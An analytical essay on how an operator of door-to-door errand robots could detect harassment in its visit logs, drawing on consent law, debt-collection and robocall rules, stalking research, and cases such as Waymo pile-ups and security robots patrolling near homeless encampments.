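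This order of questions suits a robot operator better than New York's. A requester can send a birthday cake without justifying it first, but has to give a checkable reason to continue after an objection. The reason should be specific enough that everyone can tell when it has lapsed, such as "until the stitches come out" rather than "wellbeing", which could apply indefinitely.

Staff should also ask how many visits the reason requires. A man returning his former wife's belongings has a legitimate purpose for every delivery, whether he sends one box or one shoe at a time. In both cases, 100% of the visits would have a confirmed reason. To detect unnecessary visits, the operator has to compare the number of visits with the number the job needs, which usually requires a person to read the list of deliveries and notice that shoes are being sent singly.

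### Applying the test to the two flats

The clinic does well on most of these checks. It can show a prescription and an end date, and the woman in flat 12 has turned the robot away on only four of 56 visits, or 7%. Whether she asked for the reminders depends on what she signed at the clinic. The four refusals might mean four missed doses or four tablets she had already taken. Neither would suggest that the clinic was harassing her, but it should find out which is true.

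At flat 30, the robot brings nothing. It asks the man whether he needs anything, which he is best placed to know. No one has confirmed a need, he never asked for the visits, and the order gives no date or event that would end them. None of the 32 visits has a confirmed reason, although asking once could easily help him, and the eight visits in the first two weeks might have come from an anxious friend.

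That zero is far below the clinic's 56 out of 56, but many kind visits would also score zero. A daughter who sends the robot every morning to ask whether her father is all right has no prescription either, so after four weeks she would have zero out of 28. A confirmed benefit is therefore fairly good evidence of service, at least if the confirmation comes from someone other than a requester with a grudge and the number of visits fits the job, but the lack of one is only weak evidence of harassment. It would justify calling the flatmate to ask what the visits are for and when they will stop, though he could give the same answer as the daughter. The operator would have better grounds for treating the two cases differently if it checked what each man had said at the door, because the father, unlike the man the flatmate sends the robot to, has never told it to stay away.

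## Checking for refusal and withdrawn consent

The woman in flat 12 has refused four individual visits, while the man in flat 30 has withdrawn his consent to the whole series. A refusal ends when the robot leaves, but a withdrawal of consent stays in force until the person consents again.

An operator that stores both refusals and withdrawals of consent as "no" will probably count them together. If it cancelled any series after three refusals, the clinic's reminders would stop, but the flatmate's visits would continue because the man has objected only once. The log should record a refusal as an event, with a time and an outcome, and a withdrawal as a standing condition of the whole series. The robot should check that condition before accepting each new order.

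### What consent changes

*When Exceptions are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) bases an account of consent for robots on the law of intentional torts, which covers civil wrongs such as trespass and battery. Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act acceptable, such as entering someone's home for dinner or punching an opponent in a boxing match. But the law recognises several kinds of consent, and some give less protection than others to the person relying on them.

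Actual consent is willingness in the person's own mind. She may state it, or others may infer it from her behaviour, as when a diner holds out his arms for the head waiter to take his coat. With actual consent, the act is no longer wrong. Apparent consent is weaker, because the person isn't willing but someone reasonably believes that she is. For example, a nurse takes the blood pressure of a patient who, unknown to the nurse, hates being touched. On this account, the nurse has permission, though the act remains morally wrong. A nurse who knows about the aversion does not have permission.

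Consent is presumed when someone knows that a person hasn't agreed but reasonably believes she would if asked. This usually happens in emergencies, such as pushing a child out of the path of a car. It can also cover tapping a stranger on the shoulder to ask for directions, because the contact is minor and customary. Constructive consent, which Sarathy and colleagues call rare and controversial, applies even when the person objects. For example, a police officer can rely on it to make a driver wait at the scene of an accident.

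The robot's first knock at flat 30 fits presumed consent fairly well. Nobody had asked the man, but most people don't mind one polite question at the door. After he says "do not come again", nobody can reasonably presume that he would agree or believe that he does. Only constructive consent could justify another visit against his wishes. It might cover an official delivering court papers, but probably not a former flatmate checking whether he needs anything.

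A knock on a door is not usually a tort, which is one difficulty with borrowing from tort law. In another of Sarathy and colleagues' examples, two students share a library table, and one keeps moving his books until several are on the other student's side. He needed no permission to move his own books until they crossed an imaginary line down the middle. Repeated visits probably work in a similar way, except that nobody can say beforehand where the line is. The operator has to judge how many knocks are too many until the man withdraws his consent, after which any further knock is too many.

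People also postpone consent or attach conditions to it, which is different from refusing or withdrawing it. A diner who covers his glass and says "not yet" is withholding consent for now, and the waiter should come back. Another diner might accept more wine only if it is a particular Malbec. If the woman in flat 12 says "after lunch", the robot should store a time to return. She could miss a dose if the robot logs her answer as a refusal, or the rest of the course if it logs a withdrawal.

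### From a spoken stop to silence

People can object in ways that are much harder to interpret than a sentence. The table runs from the clearest signal to the weakest.

| Signal | How to store it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient says "do not come again" | Withdrawal, in force at once | He may be angry about something else and regret it an hour later |
| The recipient switches visits off in an account | Withdrawal, for whatever the setting covers | Someone who knows the password may have changed the setting |
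| The recipient closes the door on the robot | Refusal of one visit | A pan may be boiling over |
| The recipient turns away or walks past | Possible refusal, for this visit only | She may not have heard, or may be fetching her glasses |
| Nobody answers | No answer | He may be out, asleep or hiding |

Even speech can be unclear. A plain "no" may turn down today's visit or end an arrangement the person accepted earlier, and people often make requests indirectly. Sarathy and colleagues leave open whether a robot should act on such a signal immediately or ask for confirmation. It can do both if it treats today's visit separately from future ones. It should leave at once, since leaving by mistake means only one missed visit, and on the way out it can ask, "Shall I skip today, or stop coming?" It should ask only once, because repeated questions would keep disturbing someone who wants to be left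 alone.

A setting is less ambiguous than speech, and the recipient can change it without facing the robot. For people without an account, such as the man in flat 30, the robot could leave a card with a code or a telephone number.

The meaning of a gesture depends on the situation. In a restaurant, a customer may put down his knife and fork in the "finished" position without meaning anything by it. A nearly empty glass at a bar suggests that the drinker has gone, unless his bag is still on the chair. Sarathy and colleagues propose giving robots rules that link such cues to permitted actions, and combining what the robot hears with what it sees. They did not test this design, so they give no error rates. Walking past a robot is probably a weak sign of what a person wants, because so many people did it in the New Zealand cookie experiment.

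Silence is even weaker evidence of consent. Sarathy and colleagues describe a taxi driver who drives through a part of town that his passenger associates with a past trauma. She says nothing, and the driver could perhaps claim apparent consent if she sued. They still think he should notice signs of reluctance, such as her closing her eyes, and look for another route. A robot outside a closed door can't see such signs.

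Silence is easier to interpret after someone has withdrawn consent, because the withdrawal still stands. The man in flat 30 objects once and never again. Software that judged each week separately might classify his later silence as acceptance of the visits, when he may have decided that talking to the robot was useless.

Small detection errors also add up when visits repeat. Suppose, for illustration, that software mistakes an ordinary reply for a withdrawal once in every 100 visits, and that these mistakes are independent. Over the 56 visits in one of the clinic's four-week courses, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99⁵⁶, or about 43%. If a single detection ended a series permanently, almost half of the clinic's courses would end early by mistake.

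Suppose the software also misses one withdrawal in ten. It will probably detect a missed withdrawal if the recipient repeats it, but not if he says it once and then stops opening the door. The operator can reduce the harm from false detections by pausing the series whenever a reply might be a withdrawal and having a member of staff read the reply the same day. This also allows the operator to make the software more sensitive, so that it misses fewer real withdrawals.

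### Why a real debt did not excuse the calls

The Bank of Scotland could easily tell that its customer objected to its calls. The Court of Appeal's *Roberts v Bank of Scotland Plc* (2013) recounts that Amanda Roberts had a current account, a credit card and a loan with Halifax, which had become part of the bank. She sometimes exceeded her limits by modest amounts, and staff began telephoning her. She made it plain that she didn't want to talk to them and wanted the calls to stop. They replied that the calls would continue until she answered their security questions and discussed her finances.

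Most of the 547 calls or attempted calls in the bank's log were in the first half of 2008. In her claim, Roberts described a day in January when the bank tried to reach her eight times in twelve hours. Five of the calls were answered, three by her parents. The calls came from many people in call centres around Britain and Ireland. She recorded some of the callers, including one who talked about the bank ringing her a hundred times or so.

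Roberts sued without a lawyer. The county court judge awarded her the £7,500 for harassment, but also ordered her to pay the £10,941.37 the bank said she owed, plus interest. The bank appealed, arguing among other things that it had good reason to ring and that its staff had been civil.

The Court of Appeal accepted that the first calls had a purpose, since a conversation might have led to smaller repayments over a longer period. But a debtor may decline to talk, and Lord Justice Jackson held that the creditor must then fall back on its formal legal remedies. The High Court of Justice in Northern Ireland later quoted his words in *Thomas Anthony Carlin and Maxine Karen Hughes Carlin v Santander (UK) PLC* (2013). After refusing to talk, the debtor still owed the money, and the bank could sue her or withdraw its services, but it could not keep calling her.

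Information Rights and Wrongs' *Bank-bashing by the Court of Appeal* also quotes the court's reasoning that, after a few attempts with the same response, "it was obvious that telephoning the claimant would achieve nothing". The court saw no possible justification for continuing. A withdrawal can therefore be evidence of purpose. A call might achieve what the caller says he wants until the person withdraws consent, but after that his stated reason no longer explains the calls. They are either pointless or serve some other end, such as wearing the person down. A call centre can make pointless calls without malice.

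The bank's point about civility also matters for a robot that says one polite sentence at every visit. The court agreed with the trial judge that the bank's conduct was "intimidatory and controlling", although many of the intimidating calls were politely worded, according to Information Rights and Wrongs. The court thought the bank could even have faced criminal prosecution.

The Belfast judge, by contrast, found no arguable case of harassment. Santander had made 95 calls or attempted calls to Mr and Mrs Carlin since June 2013, roughly one every second day. Mr Carlin said he had told the bank that he didn't want to speak to it, and that it had largely ignored him. But the couple were £16,000 in arrears on a £213,000 mortgage, five other accounts were also in arrears, and many of the calls had reached only an answering machine. The judge accepted that another court might disagree after hearing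 oral evidence.

So continuing after an objection is not automatically harassment in law, and the number of calls and the size of the debt can matter. But the decision doesn't fit easily with *Roberts*, because a larger debt doesn't obviously weaken a person's right to end a conversation. An operator would be unwise to assume from this decision that 95 visits would be lawful.

The *Carlin* judgment is more useful on what an organisation must do once it has to stop. An interim court order required Santander to stop, but letters kept arriving. One of the bank's explanations was that its central computer was in Spain. The judge accepted that the bank hadn't deliberately defied the order, and that lending rules required some of the letters. But he didn't accept the computer's location as an excuse, or the use of a debt collection agency, because the bank should have informed the agency promptly.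 For a robot company, this means that when someone tells one robot they withdraw consent, the company must pass that on to the rest of the fleet, any subcontractors and the software that holds next week's orders.

### Rules that make automated callers stop

The United States has detailed rules for withdrawing consent to robocalls, meaning calls or texts from an automatic dialling system and calls that use an artificial or recorded voice. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act generally requires prior consent for robocalls and lets recipients sue over unlawful ones. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the rules, changed them substantially in 2026.

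Since 2015, people had been able to withdraw consent in any reasonable manner. The FCC reasoned at the time that letting a caller accept only one method would "materially impair" this right, according to DLA Piper's *FCC TCPA Rule Lets Businesses Designate An Exclusive Opt-out Method* (2026). People then argued over what was reasonable. Law360's *How FCC Robocall Rules Reshape TCPA Opt-Out Compliance* lists claims by people who said they had opted out through a website's chatbot, in a letter to headquarters, or in a text that used none of the standard words.

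On 30 September 2026, the FCC voted 3–0 to reverse its position. The new rules, described in National Law Review's *FCC Adopts Overhaul of TCPA Consent Revocation Rules* (2026), let a caller require people to withdraw consent by one or more of three methods: a voice or key-press option during the call, a reply text containing one of seven standard words such as "stop", or a website or telephone number. The caller must state the method clearly in every call or text and honour a withdrawal within a reasonable time of no more than ten business days. The rules take effect on 25 November 2026.

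The FCC also narrowed what a withdrawal covers. An earlier version of the rule would have made one opt-out end all robocalls from that caller, but the FCC's staff postponed it twice and it never took effect (National Law Review, *FCC Narrows the TCPA “Revoke All” Rule, Permits Exclusive Opt-Out Methods*, 2026). A caller may now apply an opt-out from an informational message to that category alone. The FCC's draft order, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), includes the example of someone who stops payment reminders but still wants fraud alerts. Both consumer groups and businesses supported the change. For marketing, one opt-out still ends all marketing robocalls from the caller.

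These rules presumably don't apply to errand robots, since a knock at a door is neither a call nor a text, but they are a useful model in some respects. A robot could end each visit by saying, "Say stop if you want no more of these visits", which would give recipients a standard phrase that software recognises easily. But the operator shouldn't make the phrase compulsory, because anybody would understand the man's "do not come again", even though it contains none of the seven standard words.

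Withdrawing consent by category would work badly against a private person with a grudge. If the man's withdrawal covered only "wellbeing checks", the flatmate could start again with "parcel enquiries". A withdrawal should therefore cover everything the same private requester sends, while leaving the man free to order his own groceries. Categories make more sense for a clinic, because a patient may be tired of reminders but still want her test results.

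The ten-day limit would also be far too slow, since a robot company can cancel pending orders within minutes. The man objects at the end of the second week, and ten business days from then would run through the third and fourth weeks, so all 24 later visits could take place before the deadline. The FCC is asking for comments on a shorter limit, such as seven business days, but that would still allow all nine visits of the third week.

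### Returning after a refusal in dementia care

Dementia care is the hardest case for this marker. Suppose a carer comes to help a woman wash, and she says "go away". He leaves, returns half an hour later, and she lets him help. In a log, his return looks as if he ignored a refusal, or a withdrawal of consent if she said "go away and don't come back". But forcing her to wash would be worse, and treating her refusal as permanent could leave her without washing or medicine for days.

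Sarathy and colleagues note that consent is legally valid only if the person has the capacity to decide. If she lacks that capacity, the "yes" that the carer gets on his second attempt is as unreliable as her earlier refusal, so it can't justify his return by itself. The justification has to come from her need for care, much as EthEl's rule allows a health worker to challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous when accepting it would do harm. A diagnosis doesn't settle whether she has capacity, since a woman may have forgotten what year it is and still know that she doesn't want a stranger to undress her.

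A better answer is to look at what the carer does after she refuses. He goes away, so her refusal works at the time. He also has some reason to expect a different answer later, perhaps because she was tired or didn't recognise him. He can change something before he tries again, by coming after breakfast or asking a colleague she likes. His colleagues can also see the record of refusals and decide that today's wash can wait. The bank's staff, by contrast, had heard the same answer many times and kept demanding the same conversation.

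An operator can measure part of this by calculating how often residents accept a return visit. If a resident accepts seven of ten returns, her answer does change with the hour. If she refuses all ten, the staff have much less reason to send the robot again. The measure fails when people give in from exhaustion, because a "yes" at the fifth attempt in an hour would count as a success. Somebody therefore needs to set a limit on the number of returns in advance.

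A robot is poorly placed to judge whether a refusal is a symptom. It should return after one only if the care staff have already given specific permission, such as one return after 30 minutes for the morning tablet, followed by a visit from a person. The permission should name whoever gave it and expire when the need ends. It shouldn't come from the requester alone, since a controlling relative could write "she has dementia, take no notice of what she says" and have the robot knock all day. If the resident keeps refusing, the staff should reconsider the care itself, or at least whether a robot should offer it.

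### The refusals in flat 12 and the withdrawal in flat 30

For each series, the operator needs to know what share of visits the recipient refused and how many visits came after the recipient withdrew consent. At flat 12, these figures are 7% and zero. The next reminder after each refusal is for a new dose, so the clinic isn't repeating the refused request, which a carer would do. If the woman did ask for the visits to end, the clinic would still have a legitimate concern about her tablets. Like the bank, it would lose only that method of contact, and a nurse could still telephone her.

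At flat 30, the second figure is 24. This is a serious failure whatever the flatmate intends, but it isn't yet evidence against him. The man objected to the robot, and if nobody passed on his words, the flatmate may have ordered all 24 visits without knowing about the objection. In that case, the operator is to blame for them. The log therefore also needs to record when staff told the requester that the visits had ended. An order placed after that time is much better evidence of the requester's purpose than one placed before it.

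A properly run operator would stop the visits when the man objected, so they would never reach 24. It should then count the orders that the flatmate tries to place after being told of the objection. One attempt could be a misunderstanding, but several, especially if they come faster than before, would be hard to explain as concern for a man who has already said no.

This check will still wrongly flag some worried relatives. A father may tell the robot to stay away after a quarrel, and his daughter may send it again that evening because he isn't answering his phone. The check will also miss recipients who are too frightened to object or who think any reply will encourage the sender. It also gives no information about the eight visits the man received before he spoke. In those cases the operator has no objection to go by, but can check whether the requester sends the robot to anyone else.

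## Checking whether one person is singled out

Over the four weeks, the former flatmate ordered 36 visits to other people, and 32 of them (89%) were to flat 30. The clinic ordered 56 visits in the building, all to flat 12.

Concentration, the share of a requester's visits that go to one person, ranks the clinic as worse than the flatmate. The clinic's figure is 100% and the flatmate's is 89%, which an operator might find alarming if it looked only at him. The Herfindahl index, a finer measure that economists use to show how far a few firms dominate a market, gives the same ranking. An operator could compute it by squaring each recipient's share of the visits and adding up the squares. It equals 1 when one recipient gets every visit and 0.025 when 40 flats get equal numbers. The clinic scores 1, and the flatmate scores 0.79 if his four other visits went to four different flats.

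Concentration fails because many people who use an errand robot have only one person to send it to. A son who orders his mother's shopping scores 100%. The flatmate scores lower only because of four visits unrelated to the man in flat 30.

### Why a tiny probability proves nothing

A statistical test can make the mistake look better supported. Suppose each requester picked one of the 40 flats at random for every visit. The chance that flat 30 would get at least 32 of the flatmate's 36 visits is about 3 in 10⁴⁷. The chance that flat 12 would get all 56 of the clinic's visits is (1/40)⁵⁶, or about 2 in 10⁹⁰.

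Both numbers rule out only that somebody picked the doors at random, which nobody suspected. Even a grandson sending the robot to his grandmother three times would have a chance of 1 in 64,000 if he were picking doors at random. Either number would still look damning in a report to a court, and the clinic's is far smaller.

The operator learns almost nothing from the fact that a requester has singled out one person, because carers and relatives do this as well as harassers.

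### Other people with the same reason

A requester singles someone out by having the robot approach that person more often than others to whom the same reason applies (the *comparison group*). To measure this, the operator can divide the person's visits by the average number of visits per member of the comparison group. A result near 1 means the requester has the robot visit the person about as often as the others.

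The clinic's reason for the visits is a four-week course of tablets, during which the woman in flat 12 gets 56 visits. She is the clinic's only patient in the building, so she has to be compared with patients elsewhere. Suppose nine patients in other buildings are on the same course. If they also get 56 visits each, the ratio of her visits to their average is 1. If they get 14 each, the ratio is 4 and the operator should ask why, though she may just be more forgetful.

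The flatmate's reason, to "ask if he needs anything", could apply to almost anybody. His ratio depends heavily on which people the operator counts.

| Comparison group for flat 30 | Average visits to the others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The other 39 flats | 0.10 | 312 |
| Four acquaintances in the building, if each got one visit | 1 | 32 |
| The requester's other former flatmates, if he has none | None to average | Cannot be calculated |

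A daughter who sends the robot to her father every morning singles him out, because she sends it to none of the other elderly men in the building. Singling out one person is therefore weak evidence of harassment when the requester is a private individual, but stronger evidence when it is an organisation, because organisations usually claim to follow a rule.

When an organisation requests the visits, the operator can ask whether it would send the same visits to anyone in the same position. Logs can't settle this directly, because the question includes visits that nobody ordered, but several records can help. A clinic, for example, may have a written protocol that gives every patient on a course of treatment two reminders a day. The protocol should predate the series of visits, since anyone can write a rule afterwards to fit one person. The clinic's orders for other patients, especially those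 just starting the course, show whether it follows the protocol.

The hardest record to get is a list of people who met the rule but got no visits. The robot logs only the visits it makes, so if the clinic has 30 patients on the course and sends reminders to only one, the log looks the same as if she were the only patient. The clinic has to supply the missing information, though the number of patients on the course would be enough, without their names.

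### Choosing whom to compare

Discrimination law has long used this method. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than one "treats or would treat others" because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or race. The claimant normally compares herself with a *comparator*, someone whose circumstances are not materially different except for that characteristic. If no such person exists, a tribunal can imagine one. The Act wouldn't help the man in flat 30, because being disliked by a former flatmate isn't a protected characteristic. The operator can still use the method.

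Deciding which differences are material is difficult. In *Shamoon*, a 2003 House of Lords case, a chief inspector in Northern Ireland had lost the duty of appraising junior officers. She compared herself with two male chief inspectors who still did appraisals. But constables had complained about her appraisals and not about the men's, so the law lords held that the men were not valid comparators, and she lost. Lord Nicholls suggested that tribunals could sometimes avoid unproductive arguments about comparators by concentrating on why the employer had acted as it did.

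A requester can exploit this difficulty by describing the recipient so narrowly that nobody else fits. The flatmate might say he worries about people who moved out after an argument and stopped answering his messages. Lord Nicholls's advice is of limited use to a robot company, which has mostly an order form to go on and can't question witnesses as a tribunal can.

The operator can choose the comparison group from the purpose stated in the first order, before anyone has counted the visits. It should then accept a narrower group only if the extra detail explains the visits. For example, a prescription explains reminders about tablets, but an argument doesn't explain asking somebody 32 times whether he needs anything. Staff can also ask the flatmate whether he would send 15 visits a week to another healthy friend who had said "do not come again". He can lie, but he may find it harder to give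 a plausible answer than to write "wellbeing check" on a form.

### Fifty cars on a dead-end street

These ratios all start from one requester, so they miss cases in which many requesters each do very little. At dusk one day in July 2025, 50 people went to a dead-end street in San Francisco and each ordered a driverless taxi from Waymo. Riley Walz, a software engineer, had organised the stunt. Nobody got into the cars, according to his account in *Road to nowhere* (Bedigan, 2025). The cars left after about ten minutes, and Waymo charged a $5 no-show fee. Waymo eventually disabled all rides within two blocks until the morning.

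Walz called this a "WAYMO DDOS", after the distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers overload a server with requests. The comparison is good because each order was valid on its own. Each customer requested a car at a place it could reach and accepted the usual fee for not boarding.

Most of the details come from Walz himself. Alphabet had not commented when SFist (2025) covered the prank, and Waymo did not respond to Hong for *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered* (2026). The street is also uncertain, since Hoodline (2025) places it near Coit Tower, at 1 Telegraph Hill Boulevard, while SFist thought it might be near the Presidio.

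Counting orders by customer would have shown 50 customers with one order each, which is ordinary. Counting them by place would have revealed the prank, because many people ordered cars to one street and nobody got in. The empty cars matter because, as Walz himself remarked, a big concert also leads many people to order cars at once. Concertgoers get in, though some give up if the wait is long. The cars waited about ten minutes, so Waymo would have needed roughly that long to know that the first ones were leaving empty, and the count could have limited the jam but probably not prevented it.

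The number of requesters matters too, because a company's own software can fill a street with empty cars. In May 2026, residents of an Atlanta neighbourhood complained about Waymos circling their cul-de-sacs, and one said about 50 had come through between six and seven in the morning. Straight Arrow's *Empty Waymo self-driving cars are going in circles in these Atlanta cul-de-sacs* reports that eight cars got stuck trying to turn around after a neighbour put out a sign warning of children at play. Fox News' *Waymo driverless cars overrun Atlanta neighborhood, circling cul-de-sacs and alarming families* reports that Waymo said it stages cars where people often hail them and had addressed the "routing behavior". However, Waymo did not tell Straight Arrow why the cars had gathered there.

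Similarly, in 2021, Waymo's cars, which then had human safety drivers, kept turning into a dead end on 15th Avenue in San Francisco. Neighbours said one came every five minutes, according to CBS News' *Self-driving cars keep turning down a dead-end San Francisco street*. Waymo said that signs restricting traffic on the next street forced the cars to make a U-turn, Government Technology reported.

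Nobody seems to have planned either of these cases, but they probably annoyed residents more than the prank did. Waymo could see the July 2025 pile-up and suspend rides without first working out who was responsible, and it had just as much reason to act on the complaints in Atlanta.

An errand robot's operator can keep the same count for each door, adding up visits from all requesters and recording how many the recipient accepts. If 12 accounts send the robot to flat 30 in one evening and the man who lives there accepts nothing, someone should look at the orders before the thirteenth visit. The count could also help when one harasser uses several accounts or couriers. It would wrongly flag flowers sent by a widow's friends on the day of the funeral if she isn't answering the door.

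### When the target is a group

Suppose a landlord sends the robot once to each of the ten tenants who signed a petition against him. Each flat gets only 10% of the visits, so every measure of concentration makes him look better than the clinic. The chance of picking those ten flats at random from 40 is about 1 in 848 million. But this is the even-spread test again, and the ten may also be the only flats below a leaking pipe. The operator has to compare them with any other flats below the pipe. It also needs someone, such as a tenant, to report the petition, because the log doesn't record it.

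The dispute is harder to settle when an operator openly follows a general rule. In November 2017, the San Francisco SPCA, an animal shelter, began using a security robot, a 400-pound Knightscope K5, in its car park and on the pavements around its block. The robot followed an automated route, and each of its four cameras could read up to 300 number plates a minute.

The shelter said it had suffered break-ins, vandalism and harassment of its staff. Its president, Jennifer Scarlett, said the robot was there to deter crime and "not to disrupt homeless people", and Knightscope also denied that aim. In The Guardian's *Big Brother on wheels?* (2017), John Alvarado says people camping nearby called it "the anti-homeless robot" and that he soon moved his tent half a block away. Lexi Evans and her friends suspected it was watching them for the police. But TJ Thornton, who camped across the street,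 liked its whistling and thought it relieved homeless people of the pressure to watch over parked cars.

After the patrols began, the encampments around the campus disappeared and car break-ins fell. Scarlett said it wasn't clear that the robot had caused either change, according to the San Francisco Business Times article *Security robot that deterred homeless encampments in the Mission gets rebuke* (2017). In the same article, local resident Fran Taylor called the route and cameras "an obvious attack" on people already struggling. The robot had also approached her while she was walking her dog, and stopped about ten feet away after she shouted at it.

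Taylor's encounter is some evidence that the robot didn't approach only homeless people. But the same route affects people very differently depending on how long they stay. If one circuit took 20 minutes, for example, the robot would pass a tent 72 times a day, while someone who spent ten minutes on that pavement would have about an even chance of meeting it once. Both would encounter it at the same rate per minute, so the shelter's claim that its robot patrols for everyone and the camper's complaint that it never leaves him alone could both be true.

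The route alone doesn't show why the shelter chose it. Scarlett told the Business Times she found the robot "much easier to navigate than an encampment", which suggests she at least welcomed the tents' disappearance. She later said the shelter had chosen its words poorly. A dated explanation for each stretch of the route would be better evidence than her remarks, particularly if the operator could compare it with a map of the break-ins.

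Some security robots have no set route because a person steers them towards people. In the Los Angeles Times article *Robot reports for security duty*, Atlanta bar owner Rufus Terrill describes sending a home-made "Bum Bot" with a water cannon up the street at night to tell people near a homeless shelter to move along or get wet. Terrill said he was after drug dealers and other troublemakers, and that he had employed about 70 men from the shelter. The shelter's director, Anita Beaty, replied that not everybody outside her building was a dealer.

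More recently, an Atlanta company called Undaunted has supplied robot dogs to guard property. Its founder told WSB-TV that the technology could "stop a crime before it happens", and a property manager described people who used to gather after hours to sell drugs and break into cars. In *Flock-Connected RoboDogs*, a post on his personal blog, a critic named Hunyar points to a company video in which a robot moves on a man who is trying to rest. The company calls the place "the property" in the video, but Hunyar thinks it looks like a public pavement. If a robot acts before any crime, its operator has to rely on other evidence, perhaps only that somebody is there at night.

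To test whether such a rule is general, the operator should record what each person was doing before the robot approached, and who did the same thing but was left alone. Suppose the rule is that nobody may sit on a wall for more than ten minutes. In a month, 20 office workers and 20 people carrying bedding break it, and the robot approaches two of the office workers (10%) and 15 of the people with bedding (75%). The operator isn't applying the rule it claims to have. Someone has to judge from video who belongs in which group, which is unreliable and intrusive, but a reviewer could check a few sample hours and keep only the totals.

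Where the robot patrols may matter more than whom it approaches there. When New York's police gave up a robotic dog in 2021 after a public outcry, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez objected to testing such machines on "low-income communities of color", according to 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*. A natural check would compare robot use in these communities with robot use in richer neighbourhoods that have similar crime rates, but there may be too few cases. The article counts only 21 known security robot deployments since 2015, at least 13 of which have ended.

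These comparisons also miss rules that only one group is likely to break. A robot that wakes everyone who sleeps on the pavement treats them all alike, but almost nobody with a home sleeps there. Under British law, a rule that applies to everyone but puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless whoever applies it can show that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Homelessness isn't a protected characteristic, but the same test is still suitable for a security robot's rules.

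For the SPCA, the question would have been whether patrolling only the car park could prevent enough of the break-ins. The shelter had a brief chance to find out after 1 December 2017, when the city told it to get a permit or keep the robot off the pavements. Morris (2017) reported in *San Francisco Security Robot Fired After Public Outcry* that the shelter gave up the robot about two weeks later, after threats and vandalism.

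## Checking how often visits come and whether they increase

A limit on total visits would be the easiest rule for an errand robot to follow, but any limit low enough to stop the flatmate's visits would stop the clinic's first. Researchers and regulators have still had to define repeated contact in numbers, and those numbers can be useful to an operator that knows why they were chosen. A change in the number of visits may be more informative than the number itself.

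### Where researchers draw the line

When Paul Mullen and colleagues studied stalkers in 1999, they included only cases with at least ten unwanted intrusions or messages over at least four weeks. Mullen, Pathé and Purcell later called these limits "intentionally conservative", because they wanted a study group made up unequivocally of stalkers. But they acknowledged that if a man had stood outside someone's house all night for nine nights, nobody would want to tell the terrified person inside that it would only become stalking on the tenth.

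A very low limit, on the other hand, can label too much behaviour as stalking. In one case they assessed, someone had applied the label to walking past a person and looking at them three or four times in about an hour. They say the limit should depend on what the label is for, so police who need to act early can use a lower one than researchers.

The choice of threshold makes a large difference to how many people count as stalked. For *The prevalence and nature of stalking in the Australian community* (2002), Purcell, Pathé and Mullen posted a questionnaire to 3,700 adults in the state of Victoria and got 1,844 replies. Of those who replied, 432 had experienced at least two unwanted intrusions that frightened them, which roughly matches the legal definition of stalking. Only 197 had experienced ten or more over at least four weeks. The researchers stopped after two reminders because people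 who had just received a questionnaire about harassment might reasonably have seen a third as harassment.

The same three researchers proposed a two-week limit in a 2004 paper, which probably drew on the same survey. Mullen and colleagues, in *Assessing and Managing the Risks in the Stalking Situation* (2006), summarise the finding that nearly half of stalking episodes were bursts of a few days that ended within two weeks, while those that lasted longer usually went on for many months. Strangers were typically responsible for the bursts, and former partners and acquaintances for the longer campaigns, which tended to be less intense.

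Once stalking has lasted roughly two weeks, a victim therefore can't expect it to stop by itself. This prediction is a better reason for a limit than caution, but it applies only to people who are already victims. A clinic's medication reminders that have lasted two weeks will probably continue too, until the tablets run out. The finding also suggests that a limit on visits per week will catch short bursts more easily than the slower campaigns that wear people down most.

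According to *Reporting Harassment and Stalking to the Police*, later researchers have often required that the behaviour last more than two weeks, include at least five unwanted intrusions, and frighten the victim. None of these numbers appears in the law of England and Wales. The 35 people in the same study had reported harassment or stalking that ranged from three phone calls to 19 years. Three frightening phone calls would meet the Australian survey's lower limit of two intrusions, but not the limits of five or ten.

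Any limit would be easier to defend if there were a natural gap between stalking and milder nuisance. In *A Wolf in sheep's clothing*, Longpré, Stefanska and colleagues (2023) looked for such a gap in 1,032 accounts from people who had contacted the UK's National Stalking Helpline. They used taxometric analysis, a set of statistical methods for testing whether cases fall into separate groups or along a single scale. One method sorts the cases by one measure of severity, splits the list at each point in turn, and compares the average of a second measure on either side. If there are two groups, the difference should peak where the split falls between them. None of the three methods produced such a peak, so they concluded that stalking is a matter of degree.

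Everyone in that sample had contacted a stalking helpline, so the study is better evidence about differences among serious cases than about where a friend's clumsy concern becomes stalking. It doesn't contradict the two-week finding, because that finding was about how long episodes lasted and this study was about how severe they were. Still, it gives an operator no reason to hope to find the correct number of visits by collecting more data.

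In *Where to draw the line?*, participants read a scenario in three parts and said when the behaviour became stalking. They tended to choose the point where the setting changed, for example from lectures to the target's home, or where the perpetrator made contact or came close. They didn't seem to rely on the number of incidents. A robot that always knocks at the same door and says the same sentence produces no such change. If a requester starts sending it to meet someone in the lobby instead, the operator should treat that as a change even if the number of weekly visits stays the same.

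### The American limit on debt collectors' calls

Debt collectors call the same people repeatedly as part of their business, so a limit written for them is closer to a robot operator's problem. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1006.14 Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct* forbids a collector to call someone repeatedly or continuously "with intent to annoy, abuse, or harass". Since intent is hard to prove, the regulation adds two numerical limits. A collector may not call a person about a particular debt more than seven times in seven consecutive days. It also may not call within seven days after speaking with the person about the debt, counting the day of the conversation as the first.

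A collector that exceeds either limit is presumed to have broken the rule, and one that stays within both is presumed to have complied, but evidence can rebut either presumption. For this purpose, under the official interpretation, collectors are assumed to intend the natural consequences of their actions, so there is no need to argue about a caller's private motives. The limits were still in force on 16 July 2026, according to the government's online text, eCFR's *Debt Collection Practices (Regulation F)* (2020).

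Four kinds of evidence can count against a collector that has stayed within the limits:

- The calls came close together, such as two unanswered calls within five minutes or seven in one day.
- The collector left voicemails in the same concentrated way.
- The person had already said that they didn't want to hear from the collector again, wouldn't pay or didn't owe the money.
- The collector had earlier used abusive language, made threats or called at inconvenient times.

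In one example, a collector calls once on a Wednesday and six times that Friday. The seven calls are within the limit, but making six of them in one day may rebut the presumption that the collector complied.

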